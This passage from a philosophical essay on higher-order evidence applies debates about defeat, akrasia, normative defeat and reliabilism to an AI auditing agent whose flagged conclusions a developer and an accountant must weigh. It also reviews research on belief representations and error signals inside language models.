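Lasonen-Aarnio has an argument that doesn't depend on whether keeping the belief seems dogmatic. She argues that if evidence of bad reasoning could always defeat a belief, a justified belief would have to meet two conditions: it comes from following a correct rule of rational belief (or at least no correct rule prohibits it), and the believer lacks strong evidence that it is flawed.

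The two conditions can conflict. In the bakery case, a correct rule of deduction still requires the agent to believe that the bakery paid twice, while a rule to heed warnings requires it to suspend judgment. Lasonen-Aarnio considers several ways to resolve this conflict.

One option is to build exceptions into the rules. Take the rule that people should believe what they seem to see unless they have reason to think appearances are misleading. A woman sees snow outside but has strong, misleading evidence that a drug makes her misjudge how things appear to her. This gives her no reason to think the appearances themselves are misleading, so the rule still requires her to believe that it is snowing. An exception could be added for people who might misapply the rule, but she could then get evidence that she misapplies the amended rule, which would need a further exception.

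Ranking the rule about warnings above the rule of deduction leads to the same problem, because someone can also have evidence that the ranking is wrong. A higher rule must then settle whether to follow the ranking. Either these higher rules go on forever or one of them is immune to doubt. If one rule can be immune, it is hard to see why the rule of deduction couldn't have been immune to begin with.

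Christensen accepts that Aisha can't satisfy all the conflicting requirements, but he thinks lowering her confidence is still her best response. Lasonen-Aarnio asks what makes it the best. A further rule for resolving conflicts would be another rule in the conflict unless some rules outrank others, and that brings back the problem of how to rank them.

The last option is a single rule, which philosophers call the Über-rule, that specifies the right response to every possible body of evidence, warnings included. It can't conflict with other correct rules because there aren't any. But Lasonen-Aarnio doubts that anyone could state it in a finite and informative way, which makes it hard to see how it could guide anyone. Accepting the Über-rule would also mean that familiar rules, such as the rule of deduction, were never correct. She then imagines someone reading a chart of the Über-rule when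 a trustworthy oracle announces that the rule's recommendation for that situation is wrong. The announcement seems to give that person a reason to doubt even the Über-rule.

She concludes that a belief can stay rational despite strong evidence that it isn't. She doesn't claim to have a decisive argument against either the Über-rule or an infinite ranking.

Bradley defends the Über-rule. He thinks that every simple rule has exceptions, possibly infinitely many, and that this is unsurprising from a Bayesian point of view. A Bayesian agent starts with probabilities that already determine how confident it should be given any evidence, so these probabilities can encode an Über-rule. He also argues that people can follow rules they can't state. For example, speakers recognise ungrammatical sentences without being able to state the rules of grammar, and Huckleberry Finn does the right thing by not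 turning in an escaped slave, even though he believes he ought to turn him in.

Bradley finds the oracle example incoherent because the Über-rule is correct by definition. He says informants can still mislead people about what the rule requires. In his example, someone seems to see a red object and is rationally 90 per cent confident that it is there. An informant then falsely says that this experience supports only 50 per cent confidence, and the person settles on 70. The Über-rule can recommend 90 per cent before the informant speaks and 70 per cent afterwards without conflicting with itself or another rule, because the person's evidence has changed.

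This is a good answer to the charge that defeat is incoherent, but it doesn't show that defeat occurs. Another candidate for the Über-rule might recommend staying at 90 per cent, and we would need a further argument, such as the one from Independence, to choose between them. If every simple rule has exceptions, as Bradley holds, the descent principle presumably has some too.

A defender of the principle could also deny that the agent faces conflicting requirements. Perhaps following a correct rule is necessary for justification but doesn't by itself require anyone to believe anything. In that case, after a serious warning, the rule of deduction would not require the agent to believe that the bakery paid twice.

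### Doubting the principle itself

Suppose Sam accepts the descent principle because he finds the arguments for it convincing. He then discovers that equally capable philosophers have considered the same arguments and rejected the principle. If this gives him good reason to distrust his reasoning about such questions, and his belief rests only on that reasoning, the principle implies that his belief is unjustified.

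Sam also seems to get caught in a loop. He gives up the principle because of the disagreement, but the principle was what made the disagreement a reason to give it up. If he then returns to the principle, the disagreement counts against it again.

The objection doesn't show that the principle is false, since a person can lack justification for believing something true. The more serious worry is that the principle gives Sam incompatible instructions. Philosophers who reply to this worry usually discuss principles about disagreement, but their answers apply here too.

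Elga proposes that such principles are exempt from their own demands. He uses Lewis's comparison with a consumer magazine to argue that a fundamental rule can't consistently recommend against itself. Bradley calls the exemption ad hoc and replies that an editor who knows that a rival magazine has more money and bases its ratings on more evidence should advise readers to trust the rival. Elga's argument might still work for fundamental rules, but Bradley says that Elga hasn't shown that the rule about disagreement is one. The descent principle doesn't look obviously fundamental either.

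Christensen answers that Sam can doubt the principle and still follow it. The loop starts only if people must stop following a principle they doubt, and the descent principle doesn't require that. Lasonen-Aarnio rejects higher-order defeat, but she too suspects that this kind of objection rests on a confusion. If people should believe that a rule is flawed, it doesn't follow that they should stop using it.

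I think Christensen's answer is the better one, but it has a cost.

This defense of the descent principle separates what Sam should do from what he should believe he should do, as level-splitters do. Sam ends up following a rule he doubts, and some of the beliefs he revises under it may be akratic. Anyone who defends the principle this way therefore can't also base it on a complete ban on akrasia. They would have to rely on Independence, or on the idea that confidence should match expected reliability.

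### Reliability after the flag

Reliabilists, who hold that justification depends on reliability, face a different problem. The agent reached the bakery conclusion by valid deduction from true premises, and the developer's warning doesn't make that process any less reliable. It is therefore unclear how the warning could remove the conclusion's justification.

*Reliabilism and Defeat* (2025) illustrates the difficulty with Una and Bianca, who are on Mars with a reliable thermometer. Both read the temperature and believe the reading. Bianca then takes a second reading, which disagrees with the first, but she ignores it. Her belief now seems unjustified. Yet she and Una would be wrong in exactly the same situations, those in which the first reading is wrong.

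The problem is harder when a warning is about reasoning. Aisha's oxygen supply doesn't affect how much fuel she has, so inferring from her gauge readings that she has enough seems just as reliable with the warning as without it.

Goldman suggested in 1979 that a justified belief must also meet a further condition: no other reliable process available to the believer would have led them to give it up, had they used it as well. Bianca could have taken both readings into account, and then she would have given up her belief. Lasonen-Aarnio objects with the case of someone who has an infallible logical faculty and gets misleading evidence that a pill has impaired it. Any process that led this person to abandon a correct deduction would be less reliable than the faculty itself. The same objection applies to the bakery agent's deduction.

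*Reliabilism and Defeat* instead proposes measuring a belief's reliability by comparing it with beliefs that people hold in similar overall states of mind, including any evidence they ignore. Bianca's belief then belongs with beliefs that people keep despite a conflicting reading, and only about half of those are true.

The comparison also has to include beliefs with different contents. Suppose a bag holds 100 slips of paper, half stating theorems and half stating negations of theorems. Someone draws a slip at random and believes it without checking. If it states a theorem, everyone who believes it is right, because theorems can't be false. But the person was only guessing, so the comparison must include the false statements they could have drawn. In Aisha's case, it must include pilots who received the same kind of warning and had reached other, mistaken conclusions.

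Whether the bakery conclusion is still justified would depend on how often the agent is right when it keeps a conclusion despite this kind of warning. If it is right 55 per cent of the time, the bakery conclusion is probably unjustified, even though the deduction was valid. If most such warnings are false alarms, as they were with the imagined automated checker when faulty reasoning was rare, the conclusion might remain justified.

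The proposal creates a new problem, because evidence that a person ignores could now help justify a belief as well as undermine it. Suppose you believe that someone's remark was stupid because you dislike them. You then learn excellent reasons to think it was stupid, but you ignore those reasons. Beliefs that people hold alongside such good reasons are usually true, so yours would count as justified even though it still rests on dislike. On the paper's account, a belief is therefore justified only if it is reliable both given how it came about and given the person's whole state of mind, and the reasons it is reliable must be sufficiently similar in both cases.

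So a reliabilist can accept the descent principle, but only after choosing a suitable standard of similarity. The paper puts some constraints on that choice but doesn't fully settle it. An opponent could count only valid deductions from true premises as similar to the bakery conclusion, and the conclusion would then remain justified. This is the generality problem again, and reliabilism alone doesn't resolve it in favour of the principle.

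### Dividing the verdict

Some philosophers think both sides are partly right because they assess different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several versions of this approach.

Paul Silva and Han van Wietmarschen separate the grounds for a belief from the belief itself. On their accounts, Aisha still has propositional justification, because her gauges support her conclusion, but her belief can't be doxastically justified. The bakery agent would be in the same position. In the original invoice case, the agent has neither kind of justification. This would be a good result for the descent principle, which is mainly about doxastic justification, and would also explain why the flag doesn't seem to affect the evidence.

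It is hard to explain why proper belief is lost, since the agent still has good grounds for its conclusion and seems to believe it on those grounds. Van Wietmarschen adds that the basis of a belief must respond to higher-order evidence, but a level-splitter will ask why it must. Silva argues that it would be irrational for Aisha to act on her belief, which suggests that she lacks knowledge and therefore doxastic justification. That inference is questionable, since it could also be irrational to act on a well-justified belief when a mistake would be fatal.

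Smithies uses the same distinction differently. He thinks Aisha has good grounds for believing both that she has enough fuel and that her evidence supports this, but as an imperfect reasoner she can't properly hold the second belief. Ideally she would have no doubt about her evidence. Since she can't achieve that, he argues, an akratic state is the best available to her. In the bakery case, his view would let the agent keep its conclusion without being confident that its evidence supports it.

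Lasonen-Aarnio evaluates a belief separately from the disposition behind it. She thinks someone who ignores a serious warning can have a justified belief and still deserve criticism, because the habit of ignoring such warnings is a bad way to pursue truth or knowledge. On this view, the bakery conclusion would stay justified, but an agent that kept every conclusion of this kind would also have kept all 90 errors in the developer's sample. In the original invoice case, both the belief and the disposition would be at fault.

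*Reliabilism and Defeat* objects that this leaves open an obvious alternative definition, on which a belief is justified only if it meets Lasonen-Aarnio's standard *and* comes from a good disposition. That definition seems to match people's judgments about these cases better. The objection gives level-splitters reason to explain why the disposition shouldn't count, but it isn't decisive, because they don't think those judgments are all about justification.

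Silva raises a related problem in his paper on the origins of beliefs. Reggie learns that his belief in God is partly due to his religious upbringing, and he becomes slightly less confident. This seems reasonable, and Silva argues that only a loss of justification can explain why. He thinks it isn't enough to say that Reggie's justification hasn't changed and that he is merely blameless for responding to something that only looked like a reason. If the same is true of warnings about reasoning, it will be hard to maintain that the agent could reasonably give up the bakery conclusion while its justification for that conclusion stayed the same.

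Schoenfield distinguishes between the best plan to follow and the best plan to make. If you need to leave home at 10:30 but always run late, the best plan to follow is to leave at 10:30, while the best plan to make may be to leave at 10. Similarly, a plan to believe whatever the evidence supports would work best if the agent carried it out perfectly. For an agent that often misjudges its evidence, a plan to heed warnings may produce more accurate beliefs, even though the agent would have to give up the bakery conclusion. Horowitz objects that if we judge plans by their results, we might also favor plans that have little to do with evidence, such as having a sandwich before reasoning.

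Alex Worsnip distinguishes between responding to evidence and being coherent. If the agent accepts the developer's warning but keeps the bakery conclusion, it responds to its evidence but is incoherent. Giving up the conclusion would make it coherent, but it would then no longer believe what its evidence supports. In the original ledger, giving up the conclusion satisfies both requirements. The distinction explains why the bakery case seems difficult, but one still has to decide which requirement matters for justification before applying the descent principle.

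Julia Staffel's *Transitional Attitudes and the Unmooring View of Higher-Order Evidence* distinguishes the conclusions that end a piece of reasoning from the attitudes people hold while still working something out. On her view, evidence of a possible mistake can make an attitude unjustified as a conclusion but leave it justified as a step in further reasoning. The bakery agent could therefore keep using "paid twice" to work out which bank records would confirm a duplicate payment, but it couldn't treat the question as settled. The original invoice conclusion wouldn't be justified even as a step, because the agent's reasoning there was poor from the start.

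## Whom the flag binds: the developer, the model and the user

Aisha works out whether she has enough fuel, notices the altitude and then has to decide whether to rely on her answer. With an AI model, three parties may divide these roles. The auditing agent concluded that the company paid the invoice twice, and the developer found the 90 errors. An accountant at the company, who doesn't know about the errors, is about to ask the supplier for a refund. The descent principle applies to someone who has good reason to distrust the reasoning, and so far only the developer has such a reason.

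### Warnings that count for one thinker

Christensen (2010) argues in *Higher-Order Evidence* that what such evidence supports often depends on who is reasoning. In his example, a volunteer in a drug experiment drinks some coffee and then solves a practice puzzle: all bulls are fierce, and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, so Ferdinand is not a bull. The experimenters then reveal that the coffee contained the drug. Of those who take it, 80 per cent get such puzzles wrong almost every time but feel normal. The volunteer should now be much less confident about Ferdinand, but an undrugged friend who knows the same facts has no reason to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about someone who reads Aisha's charts and dials from the ground.

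Some flags on AI models do not apply to a user who does the same work herself. If a reviewer found that the agent often compares the wrong rows, an accountant who compared the rows herself could ignore the finding. The invoice flag is different because the problem is partly in the ledger, where separate invoices can share an identifier. If the accountant looked up the two entries and drew the same inference, she would run the same risk as the agent.

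Christensen's point also doesn't apply to people who have only the agent's report. The observer on the ground can disregard Aisha's altitude because she can read the dials herself. If she could only hear Aisha say over the radio that there was enough fuel, she would have to take the altitude into account too.

### The developer's belief

For a developer who has only the report, the flag is evidence about her source, and it undercuts her belief much as the red light undercuts a belief about the wall. She had good reason to trust the agent's reports until she drew the sample, because 92 per cent of its conclusions were right. Unlike Aisha, she doesn't have to doubt her own reasoning.

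This makes the developer's case easier to settle than Aisha's. Even philosophers who think Aisha may keep her belief can agree that the developer shouldn't believe the invoice conclusion on the agent's word alone.

The same is true in the bakery case, even though the flag there was misleading. The manual and the ledger entries entailed the agent's conclusion, but a developer who hasn't read them has only a report and a record of errors. Her belief can therefore lose its justification even if the agent's conclusion keeps it. If she reads the manual and the entries and makes the deduction herself, she has her own grounds, and the agent's errors elsewhere give her little reason to doubt them.

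### The user who has not heard about the flag

The accountant's belief rests on testimony, so how well justified it is depends partly on the source. In *Evidentialism & Normative Expectations*, Matheson describes two economists, Pat and Kat, both asked whether a tax plan will pay for itself. Kat studies it for a month while Pat watches the World Cup. Pat then overhears Kat say that the plan will add to the deficit and, knowing Kat's credentials, believes it. Matheson thinks Pat may know this just as Kat does. But the agent's conclusion about the invoice, unlike Kat's about the tax plan, was poorly supported, and a new user, unlike Pat, may know nothing about the source's record.

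Graf (2025), in *Epistemic Justification and Higher-Order Requirements*, argues that a belief is justified only if the believer has evidence that it is well supported. He imagines Sandra, who has been blind from birth and has never heard of eyesight. She puts on a waistcoat that turns camera images into patterns of touch, has something like a visual experience and correctly believes that there is a round object in front of her. Graf thinks she isn't justified until she has tested this new sense. Alston's example of a newspaper reader who had never considered whether the paper was reliable suggests the opposite. If Graf is right, a user with no evidence about the agent wasn't justified in believing its report even before the developer raised the flag.

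Suppose the accountant does know that the agent is right 92 per cent of the time. The developer has published a notice about shared identifiers, but she hasn't read it, even though her firm expects her to read such notices before acting on a report. Some philosophers think the unread notice can still remove her justification. They call this normative defeat. Sanford Goldberg, its best-known defender, credits Jennifer Lackey with introducing the idea in 1999.

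In Goldberg's version, as Matheson presents it, normative defeat has these conditions:

1. The person believes something on evidence that supports it.
2. Other people are entitled to expect something of the person's knowledge or evidence on the matter.
3. Meeting that expectation would have given the person further evidence, which they lack.
4. The old and new evidence together would not justify the belief.

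The accountant seems to meet all four, since her evidence plus the notice would support "paid twice" only to about 55 per cent. Goldberg's example is a couple, Jackie and Jill, who keep a shopping list on the refrigerator door. Jackie goes shopping without checking the list and believes that they need only apples, although Jill has added milk. Jill thinks Jackie had no right to that belief. In *Should have known*, Goldberg (2017) argues that people sometimes should have known something that their evidence at the time put them in no position to know. He prefers to explain such cases by normative defeat, but in *Normative expectations in epistemology* he says that he cannot claim to vindicate it there.

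One reply is that Jackie already has a reason for doubt because she knows that the list often changes, and the accountant may likewise know that the developer often publishes notices. Matheson agrees with Goldberg that this reply doesn't cover every case. For example, Minh, a lawyer, researched an area of law a year ago. The area rarely changes, and a trusted colleague has wrongly assured him that it hasn't changed since. Minh's evidence supports his belief that the law is the same, but he was still expected to check.

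Matheson mainly objects that normative defeat lets two people with the same evidence differ in what they are justified in believing. He imagines Lenny, a lawyer who hasn't read the law that bears on his clients' case. The clients leave him a message dismissing him, then another rehiring him, and he hears neither until later. On Goldberg's account, Lenny regains his justification when the clients stop expecting anything of him and loses it again when they rehire him. Matheson also finds it strange that unread evidence can count against a belief but never in its favour.

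Benton (2016), in *Knowledge and Evidence You Should Have Had*, criticises a related principle of Goldberg's, that a belief can be no more justified than it would have been if the person had acquired the evidence they should have had. If we measure justification by probability, the accountant's report alone might support "paid twice" to 92 per cent, but the unread notice would already limit her justification to 55 per cent. Reading the notice would then lower it no further. Benton finds this odd because learning the bad news is what should lower her justification.

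Critics also object to making justification depend on social expectations. *Evidence You Should Have Had and Resistance* argues that Goldberg's approach lets problematic social norms interfere with standards for belief. For example, if nobody at a firm expected its accountants to read safety notices, their beliefs might be better justified than those of accountants at a more careful firm. Goldberg can reply that only legitimate expectations count, but then he needs a standard of legitimacy that doesn't just follow local custom.

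One can also hold that unread evidence threatens knowledge but not justification. Goldberg says in *Unpossessed evidence revisited* that Gilbert Harman, whose 1973 examples often appear in this debate, would have taken this view.

Matheson proposes that the accountant's belief is justified but not "robustly" justified, because robust justification also requires that she gathered her evidence responsibly. This seems the better view, because it explains how her belief can be flawed without making its justification depend on messages she hasn't heard. The two views differ little in practice for the firm. Benton quotes Goldberg's point that people who lack evidence they should have had expose the people they inform to an additional risk of falsehood. The accountant passes on that risk if she tells the supplier that the company paid twice.

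On either view, she is not at fault if the developer keeps the flag private, since nobody could then expect her to know about it. She could be justified, even robustly justified, in believing a conclusion that the developer knows is only slightly more likely to be true than false. A reliabilist might still call her belief unjustified, but only if the relevant process is trusting the agent's reports about shared identifiers rather than its reports in general.

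### Whether the model believes its output

The descent principle can make the model's conclusion unjustified only if the model has something like a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for deciding whether a state inside a language model deserves the name. Each comes in degrees:

- *Accuracy:* the state should mostly mark true claims as true, on subjects where the model ought to know the answer.
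- *Coherence:* it should fit with the model's other such states and survive rewording, so that marking "Paris is in France" as true goes with marking its negation as false.
- *Uniformity:* it should take the same form across subjects, so that researchers can read it in areas where they don't already know the answer.
- *Use:* the model should rely on it, in the way one relies on a belief, when producing its output.

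These criteria are hard to meet. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that seemed to read a model's beliefs with more than 80 per cent accuracy. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had apparently found something that merely coincided with truth in the original sentences. To test whether a model uses an internal state, researchers can alter that state and see whether the model's answers get worse, but Herrmann and Levinstein say that no comprehensive tests of this kind exist yet.

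They considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of accurate ones, but decided that reasonableness was too hard to test and less useful for explaining a model's success. Their criteria could therefore help establish that the agent believes the company paid twice, but not whether that belief is justified.

Agolli looks instead at how a state affects the agent's ongoing work. If the agent believes that the company paid twice, it should use this as an unqualified premise and act on it, for instance by drafting a refund request. If "paid twice" is only a working hypothesis, the agent should use it conditionally to decide what to check. A judgment that the belief is unjustified should likewise affect how the agent reports its conclusion and whether it asks for verification. It isn't enough for the agent to answer "paid twice" to one prompt and "my analysis doesn't justify that" to another.

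Agolli also proposes an experiment to tell whether an agent has two separate attitudes. The experimenter first changes an internal signal, such as confidence, while leaving an evaluator's warning the same. This should change whether the agent keeps its conclusion but not how it assesses that conclusion. The experimenter then changes the evaluator's track record but not the signal. If the signal is strong, this should change how the agent assesses its conclusion but not whether it keeps it. The test suits an auditing agent better than a chatbot. Herrmann and Levinstein look inside models partly because they think models' behaviour is too limited to reveal stable beliefs, but an agent that opens files and drafts requests provides more behaviour to study.

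If models turn out to have no beliefs, the agent can't be epistemically akratic, and it has no beliefs for the flag to make unjustified. The developer and the accountant would still have beliefs that rest on the agent's output, and people could still measure how often its reasoning succeeds. Agolli adds that a system with one process for keeping conclusions and another for assessing them would still need a way to handle conflicts between the two. The dispute about Aisha's kind of doubt would largely disappear, since the flag is ordinary evidence about a source for people who rely only on the report.

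### When the output was produced

Who has a reason for distrust also depends on when the agent produced the output.

When the agent first concluded, before the flag, that the company had paid twice, neither it nor the developer had the evidence from the sample. The developer got that evidence later, and the accountant will get it when someone tells her, but the agent may never get it. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that standard language models keep no memory between sessions, so the model may no longer hold the conclusion. If the agent saved the conclusion in a file, a later session may read it and treat it as extra support. Christensen discusses a similar case, in which Alice believes something on the basis of evidence she shares with Ben. Her belief can serve as a check on Ben's reasoning, but not on her own. A later session that reasons the same way is more like Alice than Ben, so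 the saved conclusion is a poor check on its reasoning.

If an agent running on the unchanged model reaches a new conclusion after the flag, the developer already has the reason for distrust, so she is never justified in believing that conclusion if it rests only on shared identifiers. The agent still lacks that reason, because publishing a notice doesn't put it into the model. Goldberg's idea might apply if the developer had told the agent to read all current notices and it had skipped this one, provided that an agent can have beliefs and be subject to such expectations. Otherwise, it seems more sensible to expect the developer to pass on the warning.

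Once the developer adds the flag to the model's instructions, the agent has the information, and if it has beliefs, its position is like Aisha's. Herrmann and Levinstein note that models can adjust to new information within a session, but the adjustment doesn't carry over to sessions that lack the information.

Putting the warning in the agent's instructions doesn't guarantee that the agent will use it. Agolli cites a 2025 study by Kumaran and colleagues, in which a model's confidence in its answer predicted whether it would change that answer after contrary advice. The model was very sensitive to advice until its confidence passed a certain level, at which point it abruptly became resistant. Seeing its own earlier answer also made the model more confident in it. This gives the developer some reason to provide the warning in a fresh session, before the agent has committed to an answer.

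In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) tested how two older OpenAI models responded to faulty reasoning. They gave the models school mathematics problems with no help, with a correct solution, or with a solution that reached the right answer by wrong steps. They also asked the models how confident they were.

| Model | Help given | Right answers | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
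| GPT-3.5 | none | 8% | 74% |
| GPT-3.5 | correct solution | 95% | nearly 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | wrong steps, right answer | 84% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | none | 24% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | correct solution | 97% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | wrong steps, right answer | 54% | 83% |

GPT-3.5 was almost as confident with the faulty solutions as with the correct ones. GPT-4o got more answers right with the faulty solutions than with no help but was less confident, so it may have detected that something was wrong. But Kim and colleagues didn't tell either model that the steps were faulty, and neither model had produced the steps itself. Their results, like those of Kumaran and colleagues, don't show whether warning a model about its own known error would reduce that error.

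The developer could test this by rerunning the 200 audits with the warning. Suppose the agent now concludes "paid twice" in 30 of the 90 cases where that was wrong and 37 of the 110 where it was right. It makes a third as many errors of this kind, but its "paid twice" conclusions are still right only 55 per cent of the time (37 out of 67). The warning has made the agent more reluctant to reach that conclusion, but the conclusion is no more trustworthy when it does. If the agent had instead kept 100 of the right conclusions and only 10 of the wrong ones, 91 per cent would be right, and the original flag would no longer be a good reason to distrust its conclusions under the new instructions.

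After retraining, the developer's sample is weaker evidence about the model because it describes the old version. It is still relevant, since retraining may have left the pattern in place, and inferring a double payment from a shared identifier is as unreliable in this ledger as it was before. Training a model against a checker can also remove the visible signs of a pattern without removing the pattern itself. The developer therefore needs a fresh sample before she can say whether the flag still applies to the new model's conclusions. Retraining doesn't make the report that the accountant already has more reliable, because its conclusion came from the old model and still rests on the shared identifier.

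## Choosing between withdrawing, keeping and checking

The developer can withdraw the agent's unchecked conclusions about shared identifiers, let them stand, or pay someone to check them. Deciding whether they are justified doesn't fully settle what she should do. Even a level-splitter, who thinks some of them may still be justified, might advise her to withdraw every flagged conclusion, because the developer can't tell which flags are misleading.

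### The policy of dropping everything

Agolli tests this policy on 1,000 conclusions that an evaluator has warned against. The evaluator is right nine times in ten, so 900 are ill-founded, meaning defective reasoning produced them, and 100 are well-founded. Keeping a well-founded conclusion earns a point, keeping an ill-founded one loses a point, and giving up a conclusion scores nothing. For simplicity, the well-founded conclusions are all true and the ill-founded ones all false.

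An agent that keeps everything scores 100 − 900 = −800, while one that withdraws everything scores 0, even though it throws away 100 good conclusions. With this scoring, withdrawing everything beats keeping everything whenever more than half of the warnings are right.

The argument for the policy comes from Lasonen-Aarnio's criticism of people who ignore credible warnings. The ideal habit is to give up a belief only when the warning is accurate. She thinks people can't normally have that habit, because it would require responding to errors they haven't noticed. Climbers, for example, can't double-check their equipment only on the days they have made a mistake.

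Agolli regards this as the best defence of the veto, the rule that withdraws every conclusion the agent's self-assessment rejects. The defence doesn't depend on whether misleading warnings destroy justification. But it assumes that the agent can't tell accurate warnings from misleading ones well enough to do better than withdrawing every rejected conclusion. An agent could do better even if it couldn't tell them apart perfectly.

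### Keeping the conclusions that a signal marks

Suppose the agent has an internal signal, such as confidence, that is present in 95 per cent of well-founded cases and 5 per cent of ill-founded ones. The agent can then use the signal to decide, keeping a conclusion only when the signal is present.

| Policy | Well-founded kept | Ill-founded kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| withdraw everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
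| keep everything | 100 | 900 | −800 |
| keep if the signal is present | 95 | 45 | +50 |

Only 10 per cent of the warned conclusions are well-founded, but 68 per cent of those that the agent keeps are. In general, following the signal beats withdrawing everything if

*P(signal | well-founded) ÷ P(signal | ill-founded) > (1 − π)w ÷ (πv)*

where π is the share of warned conclusions that are well-founded, v is the gain from keeping a well-founded one and w is the loss from keeping an ill-founded one. The right-hand side is 9 in this example, and the signal's ratio is 19.

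This condition is hard to meet. A signal present in 80 per cent of well-founded cases and 20 per cent of ill-founded ones fails it, because the ratio is only 4. An agent that followed that signal would score 80 − 180 = −100. If a mistake counts three times as much as a success, the required ratio rises to 27, and an agent following even Agolli's signal would score −40. The required ratio also rises as warnings become more accurate. With equal weights and an evaluator that is right 99 times in 100, the signal would have to be more than 99 times as common in well-founded cases as in ill-founded ones.

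### Where the veto acts

The agent in the example also has a self-assessment, which can't use the signal and is based on a different cue, such as a favourable result from a fallible check of the inference. Agolli distributes the 1,000 cases as follows.

| Signal | Cue | Well-founded | Ill-founded |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 38 | 1 |
| present | absent | 57 | 44 |
| absent | present | 2 | 19 |
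| absent | absent | 3 | 836 |

The self-assessment approves all 60 conclusions where the cue is present, because 40 of them are well-founded, and rejects all 940 where it is absent, because only 60 of those are. It is therefore right about 40 + 880 = 920 of the 1,000 cases.

The veto changes nothing when the agent has already dropped a conclusion. It affects only the second row, where the agent keeps 101 conclusions that the self-assessment rejects. The self-assessment is wrong about 57 of them, and imposing the veto lowers the agent's score from 50 to 37.

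An assessment that is right 92 per cent of the time can still be a poor basis for a veto, because the veto matters only when the assessment rejects a conclusion the agent would otherwise keep. Most of the correct rejections concern conclusions the agent would drop anyway. The other rejected conclusions are those for which the signal is present, and it is present mostly when the reasoning was sound. A developer who knew only the overall accuracy could not tell whether the veto helped.

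Two other rules are no safer, because neither depends on whether the contested reasoning was good. Under the first, which Agolli calls the echo, the agent approves whatever it keeps when it assesses itself. Under the second, a designer trains the agent so that its conclusions and self-assessments agree, without specifying which of them should change.

Agolli describes two groups of 1,000 warned conclusions. In each group, 100 conclusions are well-founded, the agent keeps 140, and the self-assessment rejects everything. Of the 140 kept, 95 are well-founded in the first group but only 45 in the second. The veto lowers the retention score from 50 to 0 in the first group and raises it from −50 to 0 in the second. The pattern of agreement and disagreement is the same in both groups, so a rule based only on that pattern must treat them alike.

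Agolli instead proposes a principle called Comparative Authority. When an agent keeps a conclusion that its self-assessment rejects, the rejection is a reason to investigate the conclusion but doesn't automatically justify withdrawing it. To give the self-assessment a veto, a designer needs evidence that it improves the agent's choices among the conclusions the agent would otherwise keep. Where possible, the designer should also let the self-assessment use the signal, or at least learn how often the agent has been right to keep conclusions it was warned about.

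### Checking only the disputed conclusions

The agent's self-assessment can help it decide which conclusions to check even when it is a poor reason to withdraw them. Suppose the agent now has to report its 140 conclusions to other investigators. Each report earns or loses a point on the same terms as before, in addition to the points for keeping the conclusion. Each check deducts 0.2 points and always reveals whether the reasoning was sound, so the agent can hold back reports based on unsound reasoning.

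| Conclusions kept | Report unchecked | Check first | Report nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 that the self-assessment approves | 37 | 30.2 | 0 |
| 101 that it rejects | 13 | 36.8 | 0 |

The best plan is to report the 39 immediately and check the 101, and it scores 73.8 points. That is 23.8 more than reporting all 140 unchecked and 6.8 more than checking all of them. Under the veto, the agent would report only the 39 and score 37 points.

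With these scores, checking is better than reporting without a check if the chance that the conclusion is ill-founded is greater than the points deducted for checking. It is better than staying silent if the chance that the conclusion is well-founded is greater than that deduction. If the deduction is 0.2, it is therefore worth checking any conclusion that is between 20 and 80 per cent likely to be well-founded. If we treat the invoice conclusion's 55 per cent chance of being true as its chance of being well-founded, reporting it unchecked scores 0.10 points on average and checking it first scores 0.35. These figures assume that checks never make mistakes, and a check with the error rates described earlier would score less.

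### A stricter standard for belief

The example shows that the veto can be a bad policy, but it is weaker evidence against the descent principle. Only 56 per cent of the 101 disputed conclusions are well-founded, which Agolli acknowledges may not be enough for outright belief. They are worth keeping only because the scoring favours keeping any conclusion that is more likely than not to be well-founded.

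Suppose instead that the agent should keep a conclusion only if it is at least 90 per cent likely to be well-founded. The likelihood is 68 per cent with the signal alone and 67 per cent with the cue alone, so neither is enough. With both it is 97 per cent, so the agent should keep the 39 conclusions that have both. At this standard the agent no longer has any reason to keep the 101 disputed conclusions, but the case for letting the self-assessment see the signal is even stronger, because the agent needs both the signal and the cue to justify keeping a conclusion.

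A signal might also give the agent a second ground for its conclusion. Agolli thinks there would be reason to count the signal among the agent's grounds if the agent had learned to check individual steps of an inference and the signal recorded whether they succeeded. Someone would also need to have established the signal's reliability independently, and the signal would need to withstand the warning. The conclusion might then no longer rest only on the flagged pattern. If so, the descent principle wouldn't apply to it, so someone can accept the principle and still reject the veto.

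### What is known about signals inside models

Agolli doesn't claim that any existing model works like the agent in the example. Existing studies measure whether a model's *answers* are correct, but the argument depends on a signal of whether its *reasoning* was sound. A signal of correctness would favour keeping true conclusions that the model reached by bad reasoning. No study has shown, either, that a signal of soundness still guides a model after a credible warning when the model can't use that signal to assess itself.

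The best evidence that models contain more information about their errors than they report comes from *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained probes on the internal states of four small models to predict whether an answer was right. The probes worked best on the states at the words of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For one model answering trivia questions, the probe scored 0.85, meaning it would rank a random right answer above a random wrong one 85 per cent of the time. Asking the model whether its answer was true gave a score of 0.74.

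A rough calculation converts these scores into points for Agolli's 1,000 conclusions, assuming that each signal's values for well-founded and ill-founded conclusions form two bell curves of equal width. With the best possible cut-off, a signal scoring 0.85 would keep about 22 well-founded conclusions and 11 or 12 ill-founded ones, for a total of about 11 points. A signal scoring 0.74 would total less than one point. The probe would be useful, but much less so than the invented signal, which totalled 50 points.

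Orgad and colleagues also found that the probes worked on new datasets only when the task required similar skills, so a probe trained on trivia might not help with ledgers. The models sometimes kept producing a wrong answer even though their internal states identified the right one.

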